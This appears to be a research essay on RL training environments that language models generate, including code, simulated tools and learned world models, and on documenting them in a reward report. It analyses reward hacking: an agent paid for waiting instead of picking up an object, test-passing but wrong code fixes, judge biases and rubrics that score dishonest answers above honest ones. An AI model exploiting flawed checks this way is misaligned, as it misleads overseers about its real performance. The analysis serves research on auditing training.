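Suppose the makers of the learning thermostat want it to practise in a thousand different houses. They could ask a language model to write each house as a program, with walls, a furnace and a family's daily timetable, that computes the new temperature after every action. They could also have the language model simulate the house directly, reading what the thermostat did each hour and writing back a plausible temperature. Or they could record data from real homes, train a neural network to predict the next reading, and use this learned world model as the house.

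These houses fail in different ways. A program can contain a bug, such as a furnace that never switches off, but the bug stays in the code, where somebody can find it. A language model has no stored temperature, so it may contradict what it wrote an hour earlier. A learned world model is most reliable for houses like those in its recordings.

The makers choose the reward separately, and any of the following kinds can go with any of the houses. A model can write the scoring rule as code. A neural network can learn to predict the reward from labelled examples, as the reward model does in RLHF. A judge model can read the record of a whole evening and score it against a rubric, a written list of criteria such as "the house was warm when the family arrived".

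*From Pixels to Digital Agents* (Luo, Luo and colleagues, 2026), a survey of reinforcement learning environments, makes a similar distinction. It defines an environment as the states, the actions and the transition function. A task adds the reward, the starting point, the discount rate and the horizon. One environment can support any number of tasks, so a model can generate tasks for an environment that people built.

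A short notation covers all these cases, with "~" meaning a random draw:

e ~ G(c)

τ ~ π acting in e

r = J(τ, uₑ)

The generator G takes a prompt c and produces an environment e with its own rubric uₑ. The policy π acts in e and produces a trajectory τ, the full record of its observations and actions. The judge J scores the trajectory against the rubric, and the score is the reward r. If code or a learned predictor computes the reward, it replaces J and usually scores each step as it happens.

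Designers often want harder houses once the thermostat can handle easy ones, so the prompt c(π) may depend on the current policy π. The agent's progress then affects which houses it trains on next, so two training runs with the same generator and opening prompt can end up in quite different environments.

### A thousand applications written as code

Wang and colleagues, at the University of North Carolina at Chapel Hill and the data company Snowflake, generated 1,000 small business applications with OpenAI's GPT-5. They began with 100 popular domain names and had the model invent descriptions of similar sites and apps. They then removed near-duplicates and applications that mostly display information, and capped each category so that none dominated.

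For each application, GPT-5 first wrote ten tasks a user might want done. It then designed a database that could support those tasks, filled it with sample records, listed the tools an agent would need and wrote the tools in Python. Finally, it wrote a check for each task that compares the database before and after the agent's attempt. If code crashed, the pipeline sent the error message back to GPT-5, up to five times.

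The average application has 35 tools and 1,985 lines of code, so the whole set contains about two million lines. Generation cost about $57 per 100 samples. If a sample means one application, the full set cost less than $600.

Wang and colleagues had two other models inspect 100 of the applications. GPT-5.1 found bugs in 74 percent of them and judged that bugs made 14 percent of the tasks impossible. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, the figures were 83 and 11.5 percent. People who checked the bugs attributed 44 percent of them to unusual inputs that the code did not handle, such as a missing value.

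Between 24 and 28 percent of the training tasks remained unsolved throughout training, depending on the size of the agent. Wang and colleagues take this as evidence that the tasks are hard, but if more than a tenth of all tasks are impossible, the impossible ones could make up as much as half of those unsolved.

The reward combines code with a judge, GPT-5, which reads the agent's trajectory and the results of the database check. It classifies the attempt as completed (1 point), partially completed (0.1), an agent error (0) or an environment error (0). A badly formatted tool call ends the attempt with a reward of −1. On the Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard, a test of tool use, an agent with 8 billion parameters scored 65.9 with the combined reward, 60.0 with only the code and 55.5 with only the judge.

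Wang and colleagues also tested how consistent such judges are by having several models score the same 100 attempts five times. The verdict flipped in 9.2 percent of cases with GPT-5.1 and in 23.7 percent with the open model Qwen3.5. A consistent judge can still be wrong. GPT-5 both wrote and judged the tasks, so it might make the same misreading in both roles.

They trained on 526 of the applications. The same 8-billion-parameter agent, from the open Qwen3 family, improved from 53.8 to 65.9 on the Berkeley test and from 26.4 to 33.5 percent on τ²-bench. It got worse on one part of the Berkeley test, which measures resistance to hallucination, falling from 76.4 to 70.8. Wang and colleagues suspect the cause is their format reward, which encourages calling a tool and penalizes refusing to. This finding would belong among the known failure modes in a reward report.

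### A language model as the whole environment

*Democratizing Tool Learning with Environments Fully Simulated* (Tang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) describes TRUSTEE, a system that uses no application code. The open model Qwen3-8B writes the tasks, simulates the user and the tools, and scores the result.

The system starts each episode by sampling one to ten tools from a collection of descriptions of real web services. The tools don't have to work, because the system uses only their names and parameters. Qwen3-8B writes a user persona, a goal, an opening message and a list of expected tool calls. The agent receives only its instructions, the tools and the opening message. When the agent calls a tool, Qwen3-8B makes up the result, and when the agent replies in words, Qwen3-8B answers as the user. At the end, Qwen3-8B reads the whole conversation and gives a reward of 1, 0 or −1.

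Tang and colleagues argue that the invented results need not be true. If the agent asks for the weather in Seattle and the simulated service reports light rain, the agent still learns to choose the right tool, pass it the right city and date, and use the answer properly, even if the real weather is different.

Consistency matters more, because an agent attempts the same task many times during reinforcement learning, and a simulated tool may answer the same call differently each time. An agent might look up an order and find it shipped on one attempt and canceled on the next, then receive different rewards for the same behavior. *Mock Worlds, Real Skills* (2026) proposes storing earlier calls and answers and including them in the simulator's prompt.

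The prompt therefore contains much of the logic that a coded environment would have in its program. One prompt in *Simulating Environments with Reasoning Models for Agent Training* (2025) instructs the simulating model to return an error for badly formatted calls, reuse any matching result from a reference conversation, and "generate reasonable results" for every other call. What counts as reasonable depends on the model, so replacing it would change the environment even if the prompt stayed the same.

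TRUSTEE also shows how a prompt can depend on the policy. A difficulty level, on a scale of about 1 to 100, rises by 3 after any training round with an average reward above 0.5 and falls by 3 after any round with an average below 0. The level controls the number of tools, the length of the conversation, how much guidance the agent receives, the user's expertise and the judge's strictness. If the average reward is 0.6 at level 48, the next round is at level 51, and the default simulated user changes from an expert to a beginner.

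Rewards from different rounds are not comparable because the judge becomes stricter. At a low level, the judge may check only whether the agent met the user's goal, while at higher levels it also penalizes invented facts and redundant calls. The same conversation could earn 1 early in training and 0 later, so the agent might be improving steadily even if the reward curve is flat.

Tang and colleagues tested the judge on 410 attempts that they could also score by fixed rules. The judge agreed with the rules 87 percent of the time, but 28 percent of the attempts it accepted were wrong according to the rules. Some of these apparent mistakes were errors in the rules, since a manual check found that ten of the 20 attempts by Qwen3-8B that the rules rejected were correct. Faulty attempts received an average reward of −0.08, close to the score for meeting most of the criteria, so the judge was better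 at rewarding good work than at punishing bad work.

Qwen3-8B still improved when it trained in an environment simulated by a copy of itself. Its score on the multi-turn part of the Berkeley test rose from 39.9 to 46.4. Tang and colleagues attribute the gain partly to information that the simulator has and the agent lacks, such as the user's real goal. When they hid the goal from the simulator, the score dropped to 43.0.

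### Which trains better, code or simulation?

Wang and colleagues and Tang and colleagues reach opposite conclusions about code environments, each in favor of their own method. When Wang and colleagues had GPT-5 simulate the tools for their own tasks, their 8-billion-parameter agent scored 52.5 on the Berkeley test, below its untrained score. With code instead, it scored 65.9. Tang and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B in code environments made with the Agent World Model method, and it scored 39.8 on the multi-turn part of the test, no better than before training. With TRUSTEE, it scored 46.4.

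Both results may be right, because the comparisons differ in more than the environment. Wang and colleagues' simulation used fixed tasks, while TRUSTEE adjusts its difficulty to the agent. When the difficulty was fixed at the highest level, TRUSTEE scored only 41.5 and lost three quarters of its gain. Adapting the tasks to the agent therefore seems to matter more than simulating the tools, and code environments could be ordered by difficulty too. The two groups also used different benchmark versions and test set-ups, so their scores can't be compared directly.

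They also disagree about how much time and compute simulation takes. Wang and colleagues call it slow and expensive because each step needs a call to a language model. Tang and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B in 30 hours with TRUSTEE, while EnvScaler, which uses code environments, took 170 hours on the same eight GPUs. A small local simulator is evidently fast enough, at least for conversations of a few turns.

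### Worlds that a network learned to predict

A learned world model generates an environment by predicting its next state, rather than by writing code or dialogue. *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models* (Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap, 2025) describes Dreamer 4, a world model trained at Google DeepMind on 2,541 hours of people playing the video game Minecraft. One part of the network compresses each video frame into a small set of numbers, called the latent state. Another predicts the next latent state from the earlier ones and the player's mouse and keyboard actions. Together the two parts have 2 billion parameters.

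Hafner and colleagues then added outputs that predict the player's next action and the reward. The recordings mark events such as obtaining an item, and the researchers used these to define 20 tasks, with a reward for completing each one. In the last stage, the policy practises entirely inside the model. Each imagined run starts from a moment in the recordings, the model predicts what follows, and the reward output scores it. The world model, the reward output and the stock of starting points stay fixed during this stage, so the prompt does not depend on the policy.

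Nothing in this last stage corrects the model's errors, whereas MuZero's real moves kept correcting its model. Hafner and colleagues limit the effect of these errors by penalizing the policy for straying too far from the behavior it learned from the recordings. They then tested the agent in 1,000 hour-long sessions of the actual game. It made a stone pickaxe in over 90 percent of them, made an iron one in 29 percent, and found diamonds in 0.7 percent. An experienced human player takes about 20 minutes to find a diamond. No earlier agent had found diamonds after learning only from recordings.

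Hafner and colleagues tested Dreamer 4's world model by having a person try 16 tasks inside it, such as building a wall or riding a boat. The person completed 14, compared with 5 in Oasis, the best earlier model. After the player had placed a few blocks, Oasis tended to generate large structures nearby, so an agent rewarded for building in Oasis might learn to place a few blocks and wait. But Dreamer 4 takes in only the last 9.6 seconds, and items in the player's inventory sometimes change over time.

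*SIMA 2* (Google DeepMind's SIMA Team, 2025) describes an agent that plays 3D games from screen images with a virtual keyboard and mouse. Genie 3, a separate model, generates photorealistic worlds from text or an image and updates them as the agent moves. Gemini scores a video of each attempt from 0 to 100 against a rubric that includes whether the agent finished the task and whether it wasted actions. A score of 50 or more counts as success. The team adjusted the rubric until its scores matched human preferences on a small set of attempts.

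The team trained the agent in generated cities, on tasks such as finding a lollipop in a candy store, and tested it in generated natural landscapes. The agent's scores rose on nearly all the training tasks, often by 25 points or more, and on most of the test tasks. The team calls this a preliminary example.

These results are weaker evidence than they appear, because Gemini's scores were both the training reward and the measure of progress. If Gemini overrated an agent that walked confidently toward the wrong shop, training would encourage confident walking and the scores would rise. OpenAI had the same problem when it trained GPT-4o on user votes and then judged the update partly by votes.

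A better test came from ASKA, a human-made Viking survival game that the agent had not trained on before. Gemini both set and scored the tasks, and the team gave it the agent's results so that it could focus on weak skills, which made its prompt depend on the policy. People then gave the trained agent instructions and watched how far it got, so this evaluation didn't depend on Gemini's scores. The agent built a shelter within an hour and progressed much further than the original agent.

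### A model that writes only the observations and the reward

People can also keep an existing simulator and have a model write the rest of the specification. *Discovering Reinforcement Learning Interfaces with Large Language Models* (Jaswal, Baghel and Chopra, 2026) describes LIMEN, a system in which Claude Sonnet 4.6 writes two Python functions, one that turns the simulator's state into the agent's observations and one that computes the reward.

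LIMEN then trains a new agent with those functions and measures how often it succeeds. Next, it gives Claude an earlier program, its success rate, recent failures and the best programs so far, and Claude writes an improved version. After 30 rounds, LIMEN keeps the best program. People still supply the task description and the definition of success. A full search cost $3 to $11 in model fees and took up to seven hours on a graphics processor.

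Jaswal and colleagues tried it on three grid puzzles, a four-legged robot that has to recover from shoves and a robot arm that follows a moving target. When they retrained agents from scratch with the winning functions, the success rates were 99, 99, 85, 48 and 45 percent. The arm had scored 67 percent during the search. Such a drop is normal after picking the best of 30 noisy results, which is why they ran the test again. The feedback between rounds was essential. Without it, 30 programs that Claude wrote for the middle puzzle averaged 2.1 percent.

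Since the reward is code, anyone can check it. In the easiest puzzle, the agent has 80 steps to pick up a blue pyramid, and at each step it earns:

r = 10 × (picked it up) + 0.5 × (distance before − distance after) + 0.5 × (just became adjacent) + 1 × (facing it) − 0.005

Jaswal and colleagues write that these terms preserve the correct optimal policy. As printed, however, they reward the agent for waiting. Suppose the agent is facing the pyramid with 70 steps left. Picking it up earns about 10 points, once. Standing still earns 0.995 points at every step, or about 70 in total. Even with their discount factor of 0.99, standing still is worth about 50. The best policy under this reward is to face the pyramid until the last step and only then pick it up, even though Claude's instructions had included "Avoid reward hacking and misleading proxies."

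The agents picked it up in 99 percent of trials, but that figure doesn't show how long they waited first. The published code is an excerpt, so the full version may contain a condition that closes the loophole. Training also lasted only about 15 rounds of collecting experience and updating the policy, so the agents may not have had time to discover that waiting earned more reward. If so, an agent trained for longer might learn to wait, and it would fail whenever it left the pickup too late.

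### What a person can read afterwards

| System | Does the prompt depend on the policy? | What a person can read | What the researchers documented |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent World Model | No | Source code, databases, tasks and checks | Bug rates, costs, steadiness of the judge |
| TRUSTEE | Yes, through the difficulty level | Prompts, and conversations if somebody saves them | Accuracy of the judge, effect of removing each part |
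| Dreamer 4 | No | Videos made from imagined runs | Human play inside the model, results in the real game |
| SIMA 2 | Yes, when Gemini sets tasks from earlier results | Videos, instructions and scores | How the team set the rubric, scores by task |
| LIMEN | Yes, through the results of earlier agents | Observation and reward code | Prompts, excerpts of the winning code, success rates |

Source code is the most useful of these because it covers what the environment would do in situations no agent has reached, but there can be too much of it to read. At 500 lines an hour, a reviewer would need about 4,000 hours, or two working years, to read Agent World Model's two million lines. LIMEN's reward functions, by contrast, are short enough to read in an afternoon.

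TRUSTEE's environments leave much less of a record. Each one exists only during a conversation, and running the same prompts again would produce a different conversation because the model's word choices are partly random. Tang and colleagues published their code and prompt templates, so others can repeat the method, but they would need the saved conversations to find out what a particular agent encountered in training.

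The rules of Dreamer 4's generated world exist only in the model's weights. People can watch imagined runs or play inside the model to learn how it behaves in the situations they try. The policy learns from compressed latent states, which are decoded into video for human viewers. A viewer can see the agent mine a block of iron and look up the predicted reward for that moment, but there is no formula to check it against.

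## Testing the report's assumptions on generated environments

Gilbert and colleagues wrote their template for systems that people design and then release. It assumes that a designer chose the specification and can give reasons for it, that one reward applies between known dates in an environment somebody can describe in full, and that changes come slowly enough for people to meet about them. It also assumes that the designers test the system somewhere other than where it trained, and that outsiders it affects can object. All of these assumptions become weaker when models write the environments and score the attempts, though some weaken much more than others.

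### A hypothetical six-week run

Suppose a company trains an agent to handle orders and refunds for online shops. Training lasts from 1 June to 12 July and uses 200,000 generated environments. A coding model writes 120,000 of them as small shop programs, each with a database. In another 60,000, a language model simulates both the customer and the shop's software. The remaining 20,000 are sessions inside a learned world model that predicts the next screen after each click. Every environment has its own task and rubric, and a judge model scores each attempt from 0 to 1.

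Training uses four versions of the generator. On 9 June the company rewrites the prompts to get more refund disputes, on 22 June it switches to a newer model, and on 3 July it adds a filter that removes tasks the agent always solves. It also replaces the judge on 27 June. A difficulty rule like TRUSTEE's adjusts the prompts after each of 500 training rounds, based on how often the agent succeeded.

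The company's staff could truthfully fill in the template like this:

| Field | Entry for the hypothetical run | Fit |
|---|---|---|
| Owner | The company; its training team wrote the report | Good |
| Dates | 1 June to 12 July, with five combinations of generator and judge | Strained |
| Contact, other resources | The training team; its design notes | Good |
| Goal of reinforcement | Resolve requests correctly in more situations than anyone could write rules for | Good |
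| Performance metrics | The judge's score, and the success rate that sets the difficulty | Good |
| Oversight metrics | Share of impossible tasks; scores from a second judge | Good |
| Known failure modes | Faulty checks, incomplete rubrics, contradictory simulations | Good |
| Deployment agency | The generator replaces task writers, and the judge replaces graders | Good |
| Stakeholders | Future shops and customers; staff whose screens trained the world model | Strained |
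| Explainability | Code for 120,000 environments, transcripts for 60,000, video for 20,000 | Strained |
| Recourse | None during training | Fails |
| Reward details | A score against a rubric that the generator wrote | Strained |
| Environment details | 200,000 shops of three kinds | Good for code, fails for the world model |
| Measurement details | Prompts and versions of both judges | Strained |
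| Algorithmic details | Learning algorithm, network sizes, settings | Good |
| Data flow | How many environments each version produced and the filters removed | Good |
| Limitations | Budget for checking; errors in the simulators | Good |
| Engineering tricks | The difficulty rule | Strained |
| Evaluation environment | 5,000 unused generated tasks, and a real shop's test system | Strained |
| Offline evaluations | Results on both | Good |
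| Evaluation validity | Generated tests share the generator's mistakes | Good |
| Performance standards | A minimum success rate in the test system | Good |
| Reporting cadence | Every six weeks | Good for goals, fails for environments |
| Update triggers | More than 10 percent of a day's tasks prove impossible | Good |
| Changelog | One entry, on 12 July | Fails |

The verdicts in the last column are inferences from the wording of the fields. Gilbert and colleagues did not apply the template to a run like this, and nobody appears to have tested it on one since. Published studies give error rates for real generated tasks and rewards, but applying those rates to the shop agent is only an illustration.

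### Goals and metrics

The company can state its goal without reading any of the 200,000 environments. It wants an agent that resolves requests correctly, and it can explain why hand-written rules would not cover every way a customer might describe a broken kettle. People still decide what counts as success, even when models write everything else. In LIMEN, for example, Jaswal and colleagues supplied the success measure used to rank every candidate.

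Performance metrics also fit well. The agent's success rate belongs among them because it sets the difficulty of the next round, even though it isn't part of the reward. A report that listed only the judge's score would omit this second influence on training.

*Oversight metrics* may be more useful here than in the systems the template was written for. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) describes a suitable one. The researchers trained a model with one judge. At regular checkpoints, that judge and a stronger "gold" judge both graded the model's answers to tasks unlike the training tasks. The gold judge's scores were never used in training, and the researchers used the gap between the two judges' scores to measure reward hacking. For the shop agent, the two judges might give 0.55 and 0.54 on 1 June, then 0.70 and 0.58 on 12 July. Most of the apparent progress would then come from exploiting the first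 judge. The company can also explain that it keeps the second score out of the reward because training on it would destroy its independence.

### Defects that came to light after training

The *known failure modes* field covers the whole domain, so the company can fill it in before the run starts, using mistakes others have made. Some of those mistakes were discovered only after a model had trained on them.

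SWE-smith is a public collection of software repair tasks, each built by introducing a bug into working software, with a bug report written by a language model. The coding model SWE-agent-LM-32B was trained on 5,016 attempts at these tasks, and the records of those attempts are also public. An attempt was kept only if its fix passed the task's tests, so the tests served as a reward.

Rajan (2026), in *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments*, compared 873 of these fixes with the correct ones. In 169 cases (19.4 percent), the two gave different results on an input described in the bug report. Some differences were harmless, such as results in a different order, so a model reviewed each case and judged 60 of the fixes wrong (6.9 percent of those tested). One of them loaded only 400 of the 589 required components. In R2E-Gym, a second public training set, the same procedure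 found 26 wrong fixes among 485 (5.4 percent).

The audit also found 15 harmless cases in which the agent's fix followed the model-written bug report more closely than the reference fix did. These tasks were faulty because the bug report and the reference fix disagreed, and a test based on either one could penalize an agent for following the other.

These rates are approximate because all the reviewers were models and the 12 software projects were not a random sample. A second model also reviewed the SWE-smith cases, where the rate is 6.4 percent counting only fixes that both reviewers called wrong and 10.5 percent counting fixes that either called wrong. Rajan also cites research in which models that learned to exploit faulty checks later behaved badly in other settings.

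The same error rate can be harmless or serious, depending on whether the errors follow a pattern. *Finding Side-Effect Loopholes in AppWorld and WorkArena Verifiers* (2026) describes a simplified mathematical model in which an agent still learns the right policy from a noisy check, as long as the check accepts correct attempts more often than wrong ones. Suppose the check on a refund task passes 80 percent of correct refunds and, at random, 30 percent of wrong ones. Correct refunds then earn an average reward of 0.8 and wrong ones 0.3, so the agent still learns to issue correct refunds.

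If the check confirms only that some refund took place, a refund of twice the right amount earns 1.0, the same as a correct one, so the agent has no reason to get the amount right. Systematic errors like this can stall training or make it collapse. In one study that the same paper summarizes, researchers made half of the training checks too lenient, and the agent's true capability fell by 7 points. A useful entry under known failure modes would therefore describe what the errors have in common as well as how many there are.

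### Who can explain the rubric?

The designer of the MovieLens ranking could explain why popularity has a weight of 0.1, but nobody at the hypothetical company chose the criteria in any particular rubric. Reviewing 200,000 environments for ten minutes each would take one person about 17 working years.

Unread rubrics can have gaps. *RubricArmor* (2026) points out that when a generated rubric omits an essential criterion, an answer can violate it without losing any reward. A refund rubric might cover the amount, the tone and the confirmation message but not whether the order belongs to the person asking. A reader could find out from a human author whether the omission was deliberate, but that question has no answer for a generated rubric.

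A company could have the generator write a justification for each criterion, but the justification can be wrong. *ImpossibleRubrics* (Qin, Xie and colleagues, 2026) describes tasks in which the honest answer is that the evidence doesn't settle the question. One task required an exact probability that the drug ivermectin prevents COVID-19, and supplied documents that reported no prevention trials. Claude Sonnet wrote a rubric that gave full marks on one criterion for answering 0.0 percent, with a note that zero was the only answer faithful to the documents because there were no trials. But a lack of trials doesn't show that a drug has no effect. An answer written to fit the rubric scored 100 out of 100, and the honest one scored 36.

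So the reason entered in a field can be fluent and specific and still be the source of the error. A reader would need to know whether a person or a model wrote it, but the template has no place to record this.

Qin and colleagues had eleven models write rubrics for 150 such tasks. In 8 to 26 percent of cases, depending on the model, a dishonest answer scored at least as well as the honest one. The rate was 13 percent for Claude Opus 4.8 and 8 percent for its successor, Opus 5. This suggests the company's switch to a newer model on 22 June could change the share of faulty rubrics even if the prompts stayed the same. But the tasks were designed as traps, and another model wrote the dishonest answers to beat the rubrics, so the percentages don't apply to ordinary refund requests.

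The measured rate of faulty rubrics also depends heavily on which model set-up does the checking. On a harder set of 45 tasks, Qin and colleagues kept the rubrics, answers and scores the same and changed only the model set-up that decided whether an answer broke the rules of evidence. Fifteen rubrics failed with the first set-up, 34 with the second and 30 with the third. An entry such as "8 percent of rubrics were faulty" therefore means little unless it also identifies the set-up used to check them.

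LIMEN shows that a reward without a human author can still have some justification. The researchers could not say what anyone intended by each term in Claude's code, but they could show what happened without parts of it. When Jaswal and colleagues let Claude write only the reward and left the observations alone, success fell to 19 percent on the middle puzzle and 1 percent on the hardest. When Claude wrote only the observations, the robot arm never succeeded. This is good evidence for having Claude write both, and arguably better evidence than a designer's hunch. But it took many training runs for each task, and no company could do that for 200,000 rubrics. The shop company could explain, and perhaps test, its prompts, filters and choice of model, but not the resulting criteria.

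### Two judges and five periods

The date field records when a reward is in force, and the company's changes divide its run into five periods: 1–8 June, 9–21 June, 22–26 June, 27 June–2 July and 3–12 July. The run doesn't fit the template's assumption exactly, but five dated rows could record it. However, the company might not notice that the reward changed on 27 June, because the new judge received the same instructions as the old one.

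*Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) breaks a judge's score into parts:

J = r_true + B + ε

Here r_true is the quality the designer cares about, B is the combined effect of the judge's biases, such as a preference for long or flattering answers, and ε is random error. Reward hacking occurs when training raises B while r_true stays level or falls.

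Suppose the agent's true quality averages 0.60 on both 26 and 27 June. The old judge's biases add 0.02 to the score, and the new judge's add 0.10 because it overrates confident replies. The average score rises from 0.62 to 0.70 although the agent hasn't improved. From then on, training also favors confident replies more strongly.

Liu, Harrington and colleagues (2026), in *Judging the Judges*, trained the same small model on medical and scientific questions with five different judges, and the final scores varied substantially with the choice of judge alone. This suggests that replacing the judge replaces the reward, even if the rubric's wording stays the same.

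### Describing code, a simulation and a learned world model

The template calls for "exhaustive details" of evaluation environments, and of training environments where applicable. The Oakland traffic report comes close. Its simulated human drivers follow the Intelligent Driver Model, a published equation that sets each car's acceleration from its speed, the gap ahead and the speed of the vehicle in front. The designers fitted five numbers to local traffic and added random noise. These simulated drivers, 800 meters of road and one exit make up nearly the whole environment.

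The code of the company's 120,000 shop programs is also a complete description of them, but it is hard to find out what that code contains. In *Training Needs Trustworthy Worlds*, Zhang, Cheng and colleagues (2026) examined 500 websites generated by a language model, with 6,842 tasks. They found an average of 12.4 defects per site, including broken links and pages that contradicted each other about the same item. Only 48.6 percent of the tasks were possible. Missing controls or steps were among the rarer defects but the most likely to make a task impossible, so a simple count of bugs would have understated the harm.

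After automatic checks and repairs, 94.8 percent of the tasks were possible. Zhang and colleagues had an interest in reporting a poor starting point because they were promoting their own repair method, but the Agent World Model researchers also found bugs in most of the applications they generated. The repairs relied on an explicit list of pages, links and database records that a program could check. If the shop programs had one task each and reached the same rate, about 6,200 tasks would still be impossible. The company could state that number in its report, which is a better answer than most hand-written reports give.

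A shop that a language model simulates has no code to check. Its replies can be realistic and still conceal errors. Liu, Hui and colleagues (2026), in *EnvSimBench*, gave seven models the exact state of a software environment, a tool call and the tool's code. Each model had to predict the tool's reply and the new state, and the researchers checked both by running the real tool. All seven models were nearly perfect at leaving the state alone when the call changed nothing, and their accuracy dropped sharply when it changed several things. The results for DeepSeek-V3.2 were:

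| Number of changes the call should make | Correct reply | Correct state |
|---|---|---|
| None | 84% | 100% |
| 1–2 | 80% | 22% |
| 3–6 | 76.5% | 8.5% |
| 7–12 | 26% | 4% |

A refund might require marking the order as returned, crediting the customer, putting the kettle back in stock and adding a line to a log. A simulator like this would usually give the right reply but get some part of the state wrong. Someone reading the transcript would see "Refund issued" and notice nothing wrong until a later reply contradicted it.

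The test was strict, since one wrong detail made the whole state count as wrong, and the models answered without extended reasoning. But the models were given the full state and the code, and simulators in training often have neither. The company's transcripts would therefore accurately record what the agent read but would be poor evidence of whether the simulated shop made sense.

The learned world model is the hardest to describe but the easiest to identify, because one set of network weights defines all 20,000 sessions. If the company saves the weights, starting points, clicks and random numbers, it can replay any session exactly. It can also try a different click and see what the model predicts, but each trial covers one case, while a line of code such as "refuse refunds after 30 days" covers them all. In their MuZero report, Gilbert and colleagues could say only that the learned model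 of the game was not accessible to engineers. The company could not write down the shop's rules, but it could add how it recorded the training sessions and how often people succeeded at tasks inside the model, as the Dreamer 4 researchers did.

### One entry for six weeks of changes

On 12 July, the company's changelog entry might read: "Run complete. 200,000 environments, three generator updates, one new judge. Average reward rose from 0.55 to 0.70." The entry could be accurate and still mislead. If replacing the judge caused the rise from 0.62 to 0.70, more than half of the reported gain came from the change in scoring rather than from better performance.

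| What changed | Number in six weeks |
|---|---|
| Changelog entries | 1 |
| Judge replacements | 1 |
| Generator updates | 3 |
| Difficulty adjustments | Up to 499 |
| New rubrics | 200,000 |

The four changes people made would fit easily into an ordinary changelog if somebody wrote each one down on the day. Nobody could usefully discuss the automatic changes one by one. People could discuss the difficulty rule in a meeting, since a person chose it, but a program would have to record its effects.

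Delay is a bigger problem than the number of changes. Suppose the new model of 22 June starts writing shops that refuse every refund over $100. The run produces about 4,760 environments a day, so by 12 July it will have produced 100,000 since the fault appeared, half of the total. In Oakland, a six-week interval left time to change the controller before the next stretch of driving, but here training ends before the meeting starts.

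*Update triggers* work much better, because software can check a threshold every hour and stop the run when too many tasks prove impossible. But the company can set a threshold only for a flaw it has already thought of. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes flaws that the model's developers had not anticipated. They bought some tasks from vendors and had models generate others, and when they noticed a new type of flaw in a batch, they widened their definition of quality. Some generated tasks, for example, depended on compiled programs whose inner workings were meant to be hidden, but the agent could open the files and work them out. Besides numerical triggers, the company would need a similar one that prompts a revision whenever a new flaw is discovered.

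Beam's developers also discarded tasks that a strong model failed to solve within a set number of attempts. This removes impossible tasks, but also some difficult ones. The filter could affect what the agent practises as much as a change of prompt, so it belongs under *data flow*, where the template already has a question about filtering.

### Tests from the same source

In the traffic example, the designers first trained a similar controller on a simulated ring road and found that it performed almost as well on an open road. They later compared the simulation with the real freeway and found the gap that led to the third changelog entry. Each comparison was informative because the two environments differed.

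The shop company's 5,000 unused tasks come from the same generator as its training tasks. If the generator tends to leave out the rule about checking who placed an order, it will leave it out of the unused tasks too, and an agent that never checks will get full marks on both sets. A new judge would not necessarily help. In the ivermectin study, the other two checkers also found all 15 failures that the first one found, but Qin and colleagues warn against treating this as independent confirmation, because all three relied on the same reference material.

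Model judges also make mistakes that a simple experiment would catch. Rajan had one model write new tests for faulty coding tasks and a second model judge whether each test would catch a known wrong fix. Of the new tests, 61.9 percent rejected the correct fix. Among the tests that accepted it, the judge approved 42, but 16 of those (38 percent) failed to catch the wrong fix when run.

This problem has a straightforward answer, unlike that of the missing designer. Zhang and colleagues trained agents in generated websites, and the agents improved on WebArena, WebShop and MiniWoB++, which are benchmarks from other researchers. The company could likewise test its agent in a real shop's test system, and the evaluation part of the template would then work as intended. Otherwise, *evaluation validity* is still the right place for the company to admit that every test came from the generator.

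### People outside the run

No real customer takes part in the six weeks, so if the agent unfairly refuses a refund, it isn't refusing a real person. The company could correctly write "N/A" under *recourse*, as the MuZero report does.

A few real people are involved before release, though. Staff at partner shops may appear in the screen recordings used to build the world model, and they could object to this. The generator and the judge also do work that task writers and graders used to do, so the *deployment agency* field is unusually well suited to generated training. Filling it in would prompt the company to say who now has the authority to reject a bad task.

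The larger group of stakeholders is affected only after release. A customer whom the released agent wrongly refuses a refund can contest the decision, and the company can pay. Contesting the training is much harder, because the customer would have to show that some of the 200,000 rubrics rewarded unjustified refusals, and the company itself might not know. Stakeholders and recourse therefore belong mainly in a report on the released product, which would need to refer back to a record of the training run. Gilbert and colleagues assumed that one document could cover both the product and the training, which was reasonable when the same team designed the reward and watched its effects.

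### Is the agent's influence on its generator a fourth kind of feedback?

Suppose that by mid-June the shop agent handles simple refunds well. The difficulty rule then requests harder tasks, and the share of disputed refunds rises from 20 to 60 percent. The agent gets better at disputes and worse at changing delivery addresses, which it now rarely practises. The reward rule hasn't changed, so a history of rewards wouldn't show the cause. The agent's own success changed what it learned next, and the three kinds of feedback don't obviously cover this.

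The difficulty rule differs from behavior feedback because it changes the environment rather than the policy's parameters. If the company froze the agent in mid-June, the tasks would go on getting harder. The rule does resemble behavior feedback in that its loop begins with an evaluation of the policy, runs automatically and exists to improve the policy. Gilbert and colleagues also seem to have regarded the order of tasks as a detail of the learning method, since they mention "hard-coded curricula" as an example of an engineering trick.

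The term "exogenous feedback" fits the generator poorly. Gilbert and colleagues reserved it for changes in the domain that lie outside the formal specification, for instance through politics or the economy, but the company wrote the difficulty rule and can log every step or switch it off. Calling the rule's effects exogenous would obscure the company's design decision. The term fits only in that the influence runs from the system to the world around it, as when video makers notice what an app recommends and start producing more of it.

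A tidier solution is to treat the generator as a second agent. It observes the success rate and acts by producing tasks, which is control feedback. If the company also trained the generator on the results, that would be behavior feedback. For the shop agent, the changes in the tasks are exogenous feedback. The original three kinds are then enough, provided that each system gets its own analysis. In practice, though, two separate reports could each be accurate and still leave out how the systems affect one another.

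The argument for a fourth kind of feedback is that the specification itself now changes in response to results. The original scheme links each kind of feedback to a part of the specification that a designer controls. In LIMEN, Claude received the success rates of earlier agents and then rewrote both the observations and the reward, so two of those parts changed in response to training. But human designers have always revised their systems after seeing results, and the 2022 white paper already called this "human-driven RL". Automating the revisions makes them faster but doesn't obviously make them a new kind of feedback.

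The objection to a fourth kind is probably right in theory, since the second-agent view describes the loop without any new concept. But the report still needs a separate entry for the loop, whatever it is called, to record the difficulty rule, the results it responds to and the history of its adjustments. The template's fields would otherwise scatter or miss this information. The entry is also needed because the judge's errors affect both the reward and the difficulty of the tasks. If the judge overrates confident replies, it inflates the reward and the success rate, and the difficulty rule then sets tasks that the agent isn't ready for.

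## What could be recorded: the generator, the judge and a sample

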